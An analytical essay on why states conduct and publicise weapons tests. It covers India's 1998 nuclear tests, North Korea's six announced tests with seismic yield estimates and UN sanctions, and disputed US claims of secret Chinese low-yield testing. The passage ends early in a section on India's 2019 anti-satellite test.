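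Vajpayee had given conditional permission for nuclear tests before the Ghauri test, and he had approved tests two years earlier, so the Ghauri test may not have been the trigger it appears to be. Kampani argues that the threat had hardly changed since 1990. Relations with China had improved, with agreements on the disputed border in 1993 and 1996, and India had moved some mountain troops elsewhere. Two former prime ministers, Gujral and H. D. Deve Gowda, said there was no threat to national security when their coalition left office in March 1998. Kampani also notes that India already had a secret arsenal as a hedge against its neighbours. In the months after the tests, the government did little to plan how it would deploy or command its weapons, which is odd if it tested because it feared attack.

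Mohan Malik, a witness at the Australian inquiry, said that Pakistan had designs China had already tested, while India's scientists were not sure their own weapons would work. This is a better security argument than Vajpayee's because it explains why India might need to test weapons it already had. But India had been in that position for years, so the argument does not explain why it tested in 1998.

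Frey (2004), in *Elite Perception and Biased Strategic Policy Making*, goes further and argues that openly nuclear neighbours left India worse off. India's conventional forces were much stronger than Pakistan's, and nuclear weapons reduce that advantage. Against China, India had no missile in 1998 that could reach China's main centres of power. Frey argues that a government concerned only with security would have given up nuclear weapons in return for guarantees, tested soon after China did in 1964, or built long-range missiles before declaring itself a nuclear power. The argument depends on Frey's own view of what was strategically sensible, which many Indian strategists did not share, but it does show that the official reason fits badly with the order of India's actions.

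### Prestige

Frey argues that India's main motive was international status. His evidence is a random sample of 705 articles on nuclear questions from India's five main English-language newspapers. The writers were the retired officers, scientists, academics and journalists who dominated the debate. After a military crisis with Pakistan in 1986–87, about a third of the articles dealt mainly with security. That share fell to about a sixth in 1991–96 and a tenth in the two years before the tests. Between 1991 and 1998, more than 70 per cent were about status, including India's place in the nuclear order and its quarrels with the United States over non-proliferation. Many writers were angry that the NPT gives five countries special status, an arrangement Indians often called "nuclear apartheid".

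Frey infers from this that status mattered more than security in the decision. That is a big inference, because the few people who knew about the 1998 preparations did not write the newspaper articles. The press would also naturally write about treaties in years when diplomats were negotiating them, and a writer who attacked a treaty as unfair might also have thought it dangerous. Frey's finding that security returned to about a third of the articles after the tests is more telling, because it suggests that some of the strategic reasoning was a justification after the fact.

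By 1998 India had already paid for its nuclear arsenal and was deciding whether to show it. Prestige is a more plausible motive for showing a weapon than for building one, so Chakma's objection that no poor country would spend so much on an arsenal merely for prestige does not rule it out as a motive for the tests. Kampani observes that Indian diplomats concentrated after the tests on winning recognition as a nuclear weapon state, not on reducing the danger from China or Pakistan, which also suggests that prestige was a motive. An Australian foreign ministry official told the Senate inquiry that India was trying to "shoot their way into the top boardrooms".

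The tests were popular at home, at least in the cities. The *Times of India* polled people in six cities within 24 hours of the first explosions, and 91 per cent approved. In a national survey after the 1999 election, however, 53.5 per cent of voters said they had never heard of the tests.

Prestige doesn't explain the timing of the tests any better than the security threat does. Indian leaders had wanted more recognition for their country since independence. Gujral and Vajpayee both wanted it but reached opposite conclusions about how a test would affect India's standing.

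### The party and the scientists

Kampani attributes the decision to domestic politics. The Hindu right had called for an Indian bomb since 1951, 13 years before China had one, and the BJP made nuclear weapons a campaign issue. In 1998 the BJP led a fragile coalition of 13 parties. Its partners would probably not have tolerated its more divisive plans, such as building a temple on the ruins of a mosque in Ayodhya or ending the special status of Kashmir. Nuclear tests let the BJP keep the government together while fulfilling a promise that set it apart from its rivals. The home minister, L. K. Advani, said that the tests were the government's only achievement in its first hundred days.

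The BJP saw no surge in votes after the tests. Chakma notes that within months it lost several state elections, including the one in Rajasthan, where the test site is. In the 1999 general election it won 182 seats, the same number as in 1998. However, the party's leaders could have misjudged the voters, so these results are weak evidence of what they expected. Chakma's stronger objection to the electoral explanation is that Rao, a Congress prime minister, had prepared a test in 1995. But Rao was also facing an election, and the BJP was attacking him as weak on this issue.

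The timing also supports Kampani. Both times the BJP came to power, in 1996 and 1998, Vajpayee gave permission to test within days. Gujral faced the same treaties, neighbours and scientists in 1997 and refused. Fair agrees that the BJP was more willing to take risks than earlier governments, but she thinks a Congress government might also have tested in 1998, given how the situation looked from Delhi.

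Scientists at India's nuclear and defence research institutions had their own reasons to want tests. Planners had expected nuclear power stations to produce 10,000 megawatts by 1980, but by 1998 they produced 1,800, about 2 per cent of the country's electricity. The defence research organization was years late with a tank and a fighter aircraft. Weapons offered both institutions a success, bigger budgets and allies in government. The scientists also feared losing experienced staff before anyone had tested the newer designs. The choice of devices in 1998 reflects these interests. Three of the five had yields below one kiloton, which a government would not have needed if it only wanted to impress the world. Officials said that the smallest explosions produced data for computer simulations.

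Scientists had been asking for tests since the early 1980s, but politicians kept refusing. The scientists' persistence explains why India could test about a month after Vajpayee gave the go-ahead, but not why he decided to test.

### The approaching test ban

After preparing for a test in 1982–83, India made no known preparations for more than a decade, then prepared four times in two and a half years. Chakma and Fair both connect this with the NPT and the planned test ban. In May 1995 the NPT's members extended it indefinitely, which also extended the status of the five recognized nuclear powers. In December the UN General Assembly called for a complete test ban to be ready for signature within a year, and American satellites spotted Rao's preparations that same month. China and France tested in 1995 and 1996 and then signed the ban, and Chakma thinks Rao meant to do something similar.

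India had called for a test ban since the 1950s, but in 1996 it refused to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty could not take effect without India's ratification, and it provided for a conference on speeding up ratification if it was still not in force after three years. Indian officials feared that this conference, due in September 1999, would put them under intense pressure. Chakma describes India's choice as accepting permanent non-nuclear status or testing before it was too late.

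Fair attributes India's 1998 tests to a change in the value of waiting. As long as India could test whenever it liked, it could put off the penalties and might avoid them altogether. A coming ban changes this, as an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose that proven weapons would be worth 50 to India if it seriously needed them, that the chance of such a need is 70 per cent, and that a test brings penalties of 30.

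Testing now: 0.7 × 50 − 30 = 5

Waiting, and testing only if the need arises: 0.7 × (50 − 30) = 14

So India waits. Now suppose that the ban will raise the penalties for a later test to 80. India would then never test later, so waiting is worth 0 and testing now, which is worth 5, is better. Expecting a ban can therefore lead a state that has not joined it to test before the penalties rise.

The American officials whom Fair interviewed in 1999 remembered India's alarm about the conference but had played it down at the time. They thought India was gaining too much from better relations with the United States to risk a test. One of them still could not understand why India would "jeopardize all of this that we were promising".

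The deadline turned out not to be real. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, and it has still not come into force. Fair calls India's belief a "fundamental miscalculation", but India acted on it. Frey doubts that the treaty itself was the problem. India had supported the ban until late 1993, and its main complaints, such as the lack of a timetable for disarmament, applied just as much then. Frey thinks wounded pride changed Indian minds. Another possibility is that governments find it easy to support a distant ban and see what they would lose only when it is close.

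Fear of the test ban explains why prime ministers decided four times between 1995 and 1998 whether to test. It doesn't explain why Gujral refused, or why India tested 16 months before the conference. The change of government is the best available explanation for that. The BJP wanted to test anyway, and secrecy kept Washington from stopping it as Washington had stopped Rao. Five episodes are too few to prove any of this, because several things changed from one to the next.

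### Pakistan's tests, the sanctions and the exemption

Pakistan announced five nuclear explosions on 28 May and another on 30 May. Clinton had pressed its prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, not to respond to India's tests, but Fair found that American officials had never planned in advance how to restrain Pakistan if India tested. India's declaration therefore led to Pakistan's, and Pakistan could now claim to be India's nuclear equal. Pakistan had probably been able to assemble a bomb for about a decade, so it gained more in public standing than in military strength. Neither state's declaration ended the conflicts that Vajpayee had cited. India fought Pakistan in 1999 at Kargil and again in 2025, and clashed with Chinese troops in 2020.

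On 6 June 1998 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172. It condemned the Indian and Pakistani tests, demanded that the two countries conduct no more, and called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and to join the NPT and the test-ban treaty. It also stated that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. The Council imposed no sanctions. India and Pakistan have not tested since, but they have kept building weapons and have joined neither treaty.

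Individual governments imposed sanctions. On 13 May Clinton used the Glenn Amendment to end most aid to India, stop arms sales and government-backed credit, and commit the United States to opposing loans to India from the World Bank and similar lenders. He imposed the same sanctions on Pakistan at the end of the month. Japan, then India's largest aid donor, suspended new loans. In August India raised about $4.2 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad, which helped make up for the lost finance.

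The American sanctions started to weaken within two months. Congress exempted farm credits in July, to the relief of American wheat growers, and in October it allowed the president to waive most of the remaining measures for a year. Clinton began issuing waivers in November. President Bush lifted the last of the test-related sanctions on both countries on 22 September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help against the Taliban in Afghanistan. Indian leaders may have expected the sanctions to be eased. Fair argues that they had watched the mild American reaction to Chinese missile and nuclear exports to Pakistan and concluded that Washington would put other interests before non-proliferation.

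The largest reward came a decade after the tests. On 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had formed in response to India's first explosion, exempted India from its rule against nuclear trade with countries that don't accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India agreed to open its civilian facilities to inspectors and to continue its voluntary moratorium on tests, but its military facilities stayed closed. Pakistan has asked for similar treatment but not received it.

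It is hard to say how much of this India owed to the tests. Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state, and Jaswant Singh, later India's foreign minister, met almost a dozen times in the year and a half after them. In Fair's view, these talks led to the later partnership, and the shock of the tests gave both governments a chance to drop old positions. But the United States had been seeking closer ties with India before the tests. Clinton had planned to visit in 1998 and went in March 2000, so the tests may only have delayed the improvement. Pakistan's experience also suggests that testing alone does not earn an exemption. India was a large democracy with a growing economy, and Washington saw it as a useful partner against China. Still, the deal required India to list which facilities were civilian and which were military, and a government that would not admit to having weapons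 could hardly have drawn up that list.

### The hydrogen bomb that experts doubt

Indian officials said that the three devices exploded on 11 May had a total yield of roughly 55 kilotons: about 43 from a thermonuclear device, about 12 from a fission bomb and less than one from a third device. They said they had limited the yield to protect buildings in a village about five kilometres away. Foreign seismologists soon questioned the figures.

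They estimate the size of an underground explosion from the magnitude of the tremor it causes. A common formula for hard rock in geologically stable regions is

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. Foreign stations recorded a magnitude of around 5.2 on 11 May, which gives a yield of about 10 kilotons. An explosion of 55 kilotons should have produced a magnitude of about 5.75. The formula depends on the local rock. At the American test site in Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the signal, a tremor of 5.2 would mean a yield three or four times as large. Indian scientists argued that foreigners had used the wrong assumptions for Pokhran, and that the signals from simultaneous explosions had partly cancelled each other out. Most outside estimates nevertheless settled between 10 and 20 kilotons for all three devices together. If those estimates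 are right, the thermonuclear device cannot have produced anything like 43. Some seismologists suggested that it was only a fission bomb boosted with a little fusion fuel.

Doubts also came from inside India's nuclear establishment. In 1998 P. K. Iyengar, a former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that India had "graduated from the fission club to the fusion club", but he later argued that the fusion fuel had only partly burned. In 2009 K. Santhanam, who had helped run the 1998 tests for the defence research organization, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had fallen far short of its intended yield. The scientists in charge of the nuclear programme rejected this and cited their analysis of rock samples from the site. Outsiders can't take their own samples, so they have to rely on seismic records or the word of the people who built the device.

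Doubt about the hydrogen bomb mattered little to some of the audiences India wanted to reach. Crowds celebrated the same day, Pakistan responded within three weeks, and nobody seriously questioned that India had a working fission bomb. The doubt matters more for deterring China, because a country with few missiles of limited accuracy benefits more from powerful warheads. For that purpose, the tests achieved less than Vajpayee's announcement implied. They persuaded other governments that India could make a bomb, which most already believed, but left them unsure about its new claim to have a hydrogen bomb.

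Only another test could settle the matter convincingly, and Fair warned in 2005 that India might one day feel compelled to hold one to get a reliable thermonuclear weapon. The 2008 exemption has given India more reason not to test, because a new explosion would put its access to foreign reactors and uranium at risk.

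## Why does North Korea announce tests that monitors would detect anyway?

North Korea conducted six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and its state media announced each one within hours. Seismic stations around the world recorded all six blasts, so the government could not have kept them secret, but it could have refused to comment.

### Six tests in eleven years

All six explosions took place underground at Punggye-ri, in North Korea's mountainous north-east. The magnitudes in the table come from the CTBTO's monitoring stations. The yields are rough estimates from the formula seismologists applied to India's tests.

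| Date | Notice given | What state media claimed | Magnitude | Yield by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | Public warning six days before; China reportedly told 20 minutes before | A successful nuclear test using only North Korean technology | 4.1 | 0.3 kilotons |
| 25 May 2009 | Public threat in April; the United States and China reportedly told shortly before | A more powerful and better controlled explosion | 4.5 | 1 kiloton |
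| 12 February 2013 | Public threat in January; the United States and China reportedly told the day before | A smaller, lighter device with greater force | 4.9 | 4 kilotons |
| 6 January 2016 | None | The country's first hydrogen bomb | 4.8 | 3 kilotons |
| 9 September 2016 | None of the date, though Kim Jong Un had said in March that a warhead test would come soon | A standardized warhead for ballistic missiles | 5.1 | 7 kilotons |
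| 3 September 2017 | None, though state media had shown Kim with a supposed hydrogen warhead hours before | A hydrogen bomb for an intercontinental missile | 6.1 | 160 kilotons |

Published estimates for the middle four tests are mostly higher, because seismologists adjust for conditions at the site. South Korea's defence ministry put the 2013 test at 6 to 7 kilotons and the September 2016 test at about 10. For 2017, *North Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults*, a report in the newspaper Yeni Şafak on a study in *Science*, gives a range of 100 to 250 kilotons. By any of these estimates, North Korea went in eleven years from the weakest first test in history to an explosion several times larger than the one at Hiroshima.

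North Korea had not conducted a seventh nuclear test by November 2026. In May 2018, shortly before Kim's first meeting with President Trump, it blew up tunnels at Punggye-ri in front of foreign journalists, but it started restoring the site in 2022. South Korean military intelligence has since told lawmakers that North Korea could test in the site's No. 3 tunnel soon after an order from Kim, according to TRT World's *Pyongyang ready to conduct 7th nuclear test, claims Seoul*. A European Union statement to the International Atomic Energy Agency, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), also describes the site as still prepared for a test.

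The Korea Times' *N. Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults* (2026) reports that the *Science* study counted about 60 earthquakes at Punggye-ri between the first and sixth tests and about 1,330 since then, the strongest of magnitude 3.4. The researchers think the explosions damaged the rock and shifted the stress on old faults.

### The warning and the blast

On 3 October 2006 the North Korean foreign ministry said that the country would conduct a nuclear test. Koh (2006), in *North Korea and the Bomb*, notes that this was unusual because North Korea had given no warning of its missile launches in 1998 or July 2006. The ministry said the test's only purpose was to strengthen the country's deterrent against an American "threat of nuclear war".

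Other governments used the six days to object. China's ambassador to the United Nations said that nobody would protect North Korea if it went ahead with "bad behavior". On 6 October the Security Council warned that a test would be a clear threat to international peace, and two days later the leaders of China and Japan jointly asked North Korea not to test. India's prime minister had given up a planned test under similar pressure in 1995. North Korea invited the pressure by announcing its plan, and it tested anyway. Other governments probably had less to offer North Korea, or withhold from it, than they had with India. North Korea received little from the United States by then, and China, its main supplier of food and energy, did not want the country to collapse.

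On the morning of 9 October, North Korea reportedly gave China 20 minutes' notice of the test and told it to expect a yield of 4 to 5 kilotons. The state news agency announced the test the same day, and Nautilus Institute's *Text of North Korea's Nuclear Test Announcement* (2006) reproduces the full statement. The agency called the test successful, safe and "a historic event" that had pleased the army and the people. It did not give the yield or the type of device, or mention the United States.

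For a week, outsiders were unsure whether the explosion was nuclear and, if so, whether the test had failed. In *A Technical Analysis*, Garwin and von Hippel attribute this uncertainty to the low yield and the lack of early reports of radioactivity. On 16 October the US Director of National Intelligence announced that air samples collected on 11 October contained radioactive debris, which confirmed a nuclear explosion of less than one kiloton. American intelligence also concluded that the device had used plutonium from the reactor at Yongbyon.

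The news agency had insisted that there was no danger of a radioactive leak. If the test had released nothing, the Americans would have found no debris, and others might have taken much longer to accept that North Korea's bomb was nuclear.

### Did a weak test cost North Korea the benefit of the doubt?

Before North Korea's nuclear test in October 2006, outsiders could estimate how much plutonium it had, but they had no evidence of how well its bombs worked. American analysts thought it had enough for 8 to 10 weapons, and a cautious enemy would have assumed that they worked. *Did North Korea Successfully Conduct a Nuclear Test?* (Hayes and Kang, 2006) argues that, having "tested and failed", North Korea could no longer rely on opacity, or more exactly on ambiguity, to make its nuclear force credible. Hayes and Kang acknowledge that its leaders might still have seen some value in a "mininuke"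 of half a kiloton.

Their argument depends on the test having been a failure, which the nuclear analyst Hui Zhang considers unproven. Zhang (2007), in *North Korea's Oct. 9 Nuclear Test*, concludes that whether the test failed depends on the yield the designers wanted. Other countries' first tests yielded roughly 10 to 20 kilotons. If North Korea planned only 4, as it told China, it may have skipped the simple, heavy bomb that beginners usually build and gone straight to a compact warhead for its missiles. Zhang says that in that case the test would not be a failure, and North Korea would be more dangerous than the size of the blast suggests.

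Zhang's point about the design is good, but a yield below 1 kiloton is less than a quarter of the planned 4. Giving China that figure in advance also hurt North Korea, because it let outsiders compare the result with the plan. Without the notice, North Korea could have said that it meant the explosion to be small.

The Washington Times (2006) reported that American analysts thought North Korean scientists would need a few months at most to correct the faults. It also quoted the former weapons inspector David Albright, who called the test "a partial success". *North Korea's Bomb*, by the Federation of American Scientists, judged that the test had not been successful but that the North Koreans had no doubt learned a great deal from it.

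Hayes and Kang were right that the test gave enemies a reason to doubt North Korean bombs, but there is little sign that anyone acted on that doubt. The United States did not become more willing to use force, and within four months it had agreed to a deal that gave North Korea fuel oil for shutting down its reactor. A rival that would lose a great deal from even one working bomb needs more than one bad test to feel safe. North Korea could also reduce the doubt by testing again, which it did in 2009. A state that relies on doubt alone cannot do this, because it has no test results to improve on.

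### What a statement adds to a seismogram

The CTBTO's International Monitoring System will have 321 stations when it is complete. Seismic stations record ground tremors, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and 40 of them will also measure radioactive gases. Most of the network now operates, although the treaty it is meant to verify is not in force.

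The CTBTO's monitoring system was only partly built in 2006. According to the organization's *2006 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test*, more than twenty of its seismic stations, one as far away as South America, still detected the explosion. Member states received an automatic estimate of its time, place and magnitude within two hours and a detailed report from analysts two days later.

Seismologists can usually tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards and produces mostly compression waves, while an earthquake, in which two blocks of rock slide past each other, produces more shear waves. A seismogram can't easily show whether an explosion was nuclear, because a large pile of ordinary explosives produces much the same waves. Proof comes from radioactive gases, especially xenon-133, that can seep up through the rock. Two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife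 in Canada recorded more xenon-133 than usual, and wind models traced it back to a release from North Korea. Half of this gas decays about every five days, so only about a sixth of what had escaped was left by then.

Monitors do not always find the radioactive gas that would confirm an explosion was nuclear. They detected none after North Korea's second test, in 2009, although the tremor was larger than the first test's. Few people doubted that the explosion was nuclear, partly because faking it would have taken more than a thousand tons of ordinary explosive, and partly because North Korea had said that it was. The CTBTO gives its members the data and leaves them to judge whether an explosion was nuclear, so an announcement by the responsible government settles a question that the monitors may not be able to answer.

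By announcing a test, a government also takes responsibility for the explosion. North Korea's announcements added little in this respect, because the blasts happened inside its territory and nobody else could have caused them. Claiming responsibility matters more when the location does not show who did it, as with the flash over the South Atlantic in 1979.

An announcement lets North Korea state its purpose, which sensors cannot detect. After the 2006 test, the North Korean foreign ministry said that the country would never use nuclear weapons first or pass them to others. Other governments had little reason to rely on these promises, since anyone can make them, but the second addressed a specific American fear that North Korea would sell a bomb to terrorists. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a big power attacks an armed state that it takes for the "crazy" type, so a state that reveals a weapon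 has good reason to claim that it is not crazy.

The most useful thing an announcement adds to the monitors' data is a claim about the type of weapon. Outsiders can estimate the size of an explosion but not the weight of the device or whether it would fit on a missile. North Korea said nothing about this in 2006. From 2013 on it made a more ambitious claim with each test, and outsiders could check these claims only in part. In January 2016 it announced a hydrogen bomb, but the tremor was slightly weaker than in 2013, so most foreign experts concluded that the device was at best a fission bomb boosted with some fusion fuel. In 2017 it announced a hydrogen bomb again, and the yield was large enough to make the claim plausible, but no seismic station could confirm that the warhead was small enough for an intercontinental missile.

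The earlier example can show when a state gains by claiming a detected test. In that example, a rival's certainty about the weapon is worth 100 to the state and prestige is worth 5. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the blast alone raises the rival's belief to 0.8 and brings penalties of 20, and that claiming the test raises the penalties to 30.

Gain from announcing = (1 − 0.8) × 100 + 5 − (30 − 20) = 15

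If silence would have avoided the penalties altogether, the last term would be 30 and the state would lose 5 by announcing the test. Announcing therefore benefits the state only if the blast would bring most of the penalties anyway.

### The penalties for testing

The Security Council adopted Resolution 1718 unanimously on 14 October 2006, two days before American intelligence publicly confirmed that the explosion had been nuclear. The resolution condemns "the nuclear test proclaimed by the DPRK" (North Korea), and the Council was acting largely on North Korea's own word. If Pyongyang had said nothing, China and Russia could have asked for proof, which nobody had yet published, and the resolution's sanctions might have been delayed or weakened.

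The Council ordered North Korea to hold no more nuclear tests, abandon its nuclear weapons and suspend its missile programme. It banned trade in heavy weapons and luxury goods, and it froze the assets and restricted the travel of people in the weapons programmes. It also called on states to inspect North Korean cargo. To win Chinese and Russian votes, the United States dropped a proposed ban on all conventional weapons and any explicit mention of military enforcement.

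North Korea replied that it had already left the NPT and was free to test. Koh objects that a declaration North Korea signed with South Korea in the early 1990s ruled out nuclear weapons on the peninsula, and he considers it binding.

Later tests brought harsher measures:

| Test | Resolution | Delay | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 1718 | 5 days | Heavy weapons, luxury goods, assets and travel |
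| May 2009 | 1874 | 18 days | All arms exports; a panel of experts to report on violations |
| February 2013 | 2094 | 23 days | Bulk cash and banking services |
| January 2016 | 2270 | 56 days | Inspection of all cargo; limits on exports of coal, iron and other minerals |
| September 2016 | 2321 | 82 days | A yearly cap on coal exports |
| September 2017 | 2375 | 8 days | Textile exports, natural gas liquids and new permits for workers abroad; a cap on refined oil |

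Missile launches led to further resolutions in between. The early sanctions hurt less than their wording suggests. In October 2006 Chinese border guards began to search trucks, and some Chinese banks reportedly stopped dealing with North Korea, but Beijing refused to intercept ships. South Korea kept open a tourist resort and an industrial park that earned the North hard currency. The measures of 2016 and 2017 were much broader and covered most of what North Korea sold abroad. By then it had held most of its tests, so the Council imposed its strongest penalties too late to deter them.

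The Council has since stopped adding penalties. China and Russia vetoed a new resolution in May 2022, and Russia ended the work of the panel of experts with another veto in March 2024. A seventh nuclear test would probably lead to fewer UN penalties than the sixth did. The absence of a nuclear test since 2017 therefore needs another explanation, such as a wish not to anger China or a lack of technical need.

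### Four motives

North Korea itself gives *deterring the United States* as its reason. Its statement of 11 October 2006 said that it had to "prove" its possession of nuclear weapons to counter the threat of war. Koh finds much of the official rhetoric tiresome but does not think the fear was mere paranoia. The United States had considered a strike on North Korea's nuclear facilities, adopted a doctrine of preemption and recently invaded Iraq. An unarmed Iraq had left doubt about its weapons and was still invaded, which gave North Korea a reason to remove doubt about its own. Later claims also fit this motive, since state media went from announcing a nuclear test in general terms to claiming a warhead that could reach American cities.

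North Korea may have wanted something to bargain with. In September 2005, in talks with the United States, China, South Korea, Japan and Russia, it agreed in principle to give up its nuclear weapons. That same month the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and the bank froze about $25 million. North Korea boycotted the talks, then tested a nuclear weapon. The talks resumed in December 2006. In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down its reactor in return for fuel oil, and it got the frozen money back that June. This is the best evidence that a test can bring concessions, but the agreement collapsed by 2009, and no comparable deal followed any of the other five tests. Kim met Trump in 2018 and 2019 but did not get the sanctions lifted.

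Hecker, a former head of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, predicted in *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program* (2006) that the 2006 test would make it much harder to persuade North Korea to give up its weapons, and he has been right so far. North Korea now seems to want recognition for its weapons more than payment for giving them up. Kim has said he could return to talks if the United States drops its "hostile policy" and respects his country's nuclear status. Experts cited in The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) think he wants this status so that he can demand an end to sanctions. A government can seek such recognition only for weapons it admits to having, so on this account the announcements are part of North Korea's bargaining position.

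*Prestige at home* is one possible motive, and the 2006 announcement spoke of a delighted army and a great leap forward. The test dates are weak evidence for it. The first test fell on the day before the ruling party's anniversary and the fifth on the anniversary of the state, but North Korea celebrates so many anniversaries and leaders' birthdays that most dates are close to one. The government also controls the country's news media and could have claimed a successful test without holding one. Prestige with the general public may therefore explain the tone of the announcements, but it doesn't explain six real explosions well. Generals and senior officials are harder to fool, and a test may have mattered more for convincing them.

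*Technical need* is the best explanation for the number of tests. The federation's 2006 assessment described a test as the one important hurdle North Korea still had to clear. It added that a more sophisticated power would need several tests, though North Korea might accept lower reliability. North Korea used the difficult implosion design, got a poor result and then tested at growing yields until it had what appeared to be a hydrogen bomb. In April 2018 Kim said no more tests were necessary, and there have been none since.

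The gap between the first two tests doesn't fit a purely technical schedule. American analysts expected the fault to take months to fix, but the second test came more than two and a half years after the first. For most of that time, North Korea had a fuel-for-reactor deal that another test would have destroyed. Its scientists may have needed the time, or its leaders may have decided that the oil and the money were worth a delay.

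North Korea's scientists learn the same things from a test whether or not the government announces it, so technical need cannot explain the publicity. Deterrence and the wish for recognition explain it better, because both depend on what foreign governments believe. Any account of North Korea's motives is still partly guesswork, since its archives are closed.

### Tests small enough to deny

North Korea had no real chance of hiding explosions of the size it needed. An established nuclear power might learn something useful from a much smaller explosion. Robert Floyd, executive secretary of the CTBTO, says its monitors can detect only explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, so a government may be able to conduct a smaller test and deny it. Such a test would still break the test-ban treaty if the treaty were in force.

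In February 2026, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired, an American official told a UN meeting in Geneva that China had secretly carried out nuclear testing in 2020 and was preparing larger explosions. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details. According to *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026), Yeaw said that data collected in Kazakhstan showed a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 GMT on 22 June 2020. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion, and he ruled out an earthquake or a mining accident. China called the American claims "outright lies" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

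Independent experts have not confirmed the charge. Floyd said his organization had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found no conclusive evidence of an explosion, and satellite pictures of Lop Nur, China's old test site, showed no unusual activity.

Floyd's statement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because his monitors could have missed an explosion of less than 500 tons. The American account is also hard to reconcile with the size of the tremor. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that Chinese tests were "in the hundreds of tons", as The Straits Times reported. The formula used for the North Korean tests converts a magnitude of 2.75 to an explosion of about five tons. It is unreliable for such small events, but the difference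 is very large. The charge is believable only if the explosion was much larger than the tremor suggests, or if American intelligence has evidence that it has not published.

American officials made a similar mistake in August 1997, when they suspected that a tremor near Russia's Arctic test site was a nuclear test. It turned out to be an earthquake under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site. The United States also accuses Russia of low-yield tests, a charge it repeated in 2024 and that Russia denies. Its public evidence against Russia is even weaker, since it has not identified a particular tremor.

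Yeaw used the 500-ton limit to attack the treaty, calling it "basically a fig leaf" if monitors cannot detect tests that nuclear powers learn from. But once the treaty is in force, its members could respond to a doubtful event by voting to send inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres.

If the charge is true, China's silence is easy to explain. Everyone has known since 1964 that China has nuclear weapons, so it did not need to announce a test to prove it. The test would have given it only data, and admitting to it would have shown that China had undercut a treaty it had signed. North Korea has never signed the treaty, and in 2006 it still had to convince others that it had a bomb, so it had reason to announce its test. Silence would be just as natural if China had not tested, so it does not help settle whether the charge is true.

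### "On an equal basis"

In October 2025 Trump directed the Department of War, the new name for the Department of Defense, to begin testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, but the order was unclear. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that this department does not test nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy does, in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle which he meant. A few days after the order, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the planned tests would not be nuclear explosions.

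In a February 2026 speech, Yeaw said instead that the United States would return to testing, though not to giant explosions in the atmosphere, and would take China and Russia as its standard. The disputed charges are therefore very important, because "equal basis" has no definite meaning unless the United States can say what the other two have done. If China has tested at hundreds of tons, an American explosion of the same size would be equal. If it has not, the United States would be the first of the three to return to nuclear explosions. Yeaw gave no date and left the decision to Trump.

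In March, while the programme was still undecided, DiNanno did not rule out full-scale underground explosions, but he told the senators that officials had not discussed tests in the atmosphere. Nobody has reported an American nuclear explosion since then, and the last one was in September 1992.

The technical case for ending the pause on explosive testing is weak. The Pentagon and the Department of Energy certify every year that the existing weapons work, using computer models and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. Some experts want explosive tests because the warheads are ageing. But experts interviewed by Losey (2025), in *Experts*, agreed that other countries would follow the United States and use the chance to catch up. The United States has held more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45, so China would probably learn more from each new test.

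If Trump meant the order to push China into arms talks, it has achieved little in public. In November 2026 he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where they agreed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

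A more modest proposal might do more about the disputed tests. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported in October that the Trump administration is pushing for American and Chinese officials to visit each other's nuclear sites. If the visits included Lop Nur and the American test site in Nevada, each side could look for signs of recent activity that a distant seismic station would miss. The visits might not settle what happened in June 2020, since China has had more than six years to clear away whatever was there.

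## Why did India destroy a satellite in public in 2019?

On 27 March 2019, a few weeks before a general election, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced on television that India had shot down a satellite. Speaking in Hindi, he called India "a global space power". India had tried and failed to hit the same satellite six weeks earlier but had not told the public. North Korea, by contrast, has announced nuclear tests that foreign monitors would have detected anyway, including one that went badly.

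### The hit and the miss

The target was Microsat-R, a 740-kilogram military imaging satellite that India had put into orbit in late January. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's weapons developer, fired a Prithvi Delivery Vehicle Mark-II at it from an island off the east coast. This missile, built to intercept ballistic missiles, carried no explosive and destroyed the satellite by colliding with it, a method called hit-to-kill. Ashley Tellis's *India's ASAT Test* (Carnegie Endowment, 2019) puts the collision at an altitude of 282 kilometres and the closing speed at 9.8 kilometres per second.

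The Diplomat (2019) revealed the earlier attempt a few days after Modi's address. According to its sources in the US government, an interceptor launched on 12 February failed after about 30 seconds. India had told Washington only that it would carry out an experimental weapon test, and had warned pilots about an "experimental flight vehicle". American intelligence nevertheless worked out that the target was a satellite. The airspace India closed in February also matched the area it closed in March. DRDO had not answered a request for comment when NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported the story.

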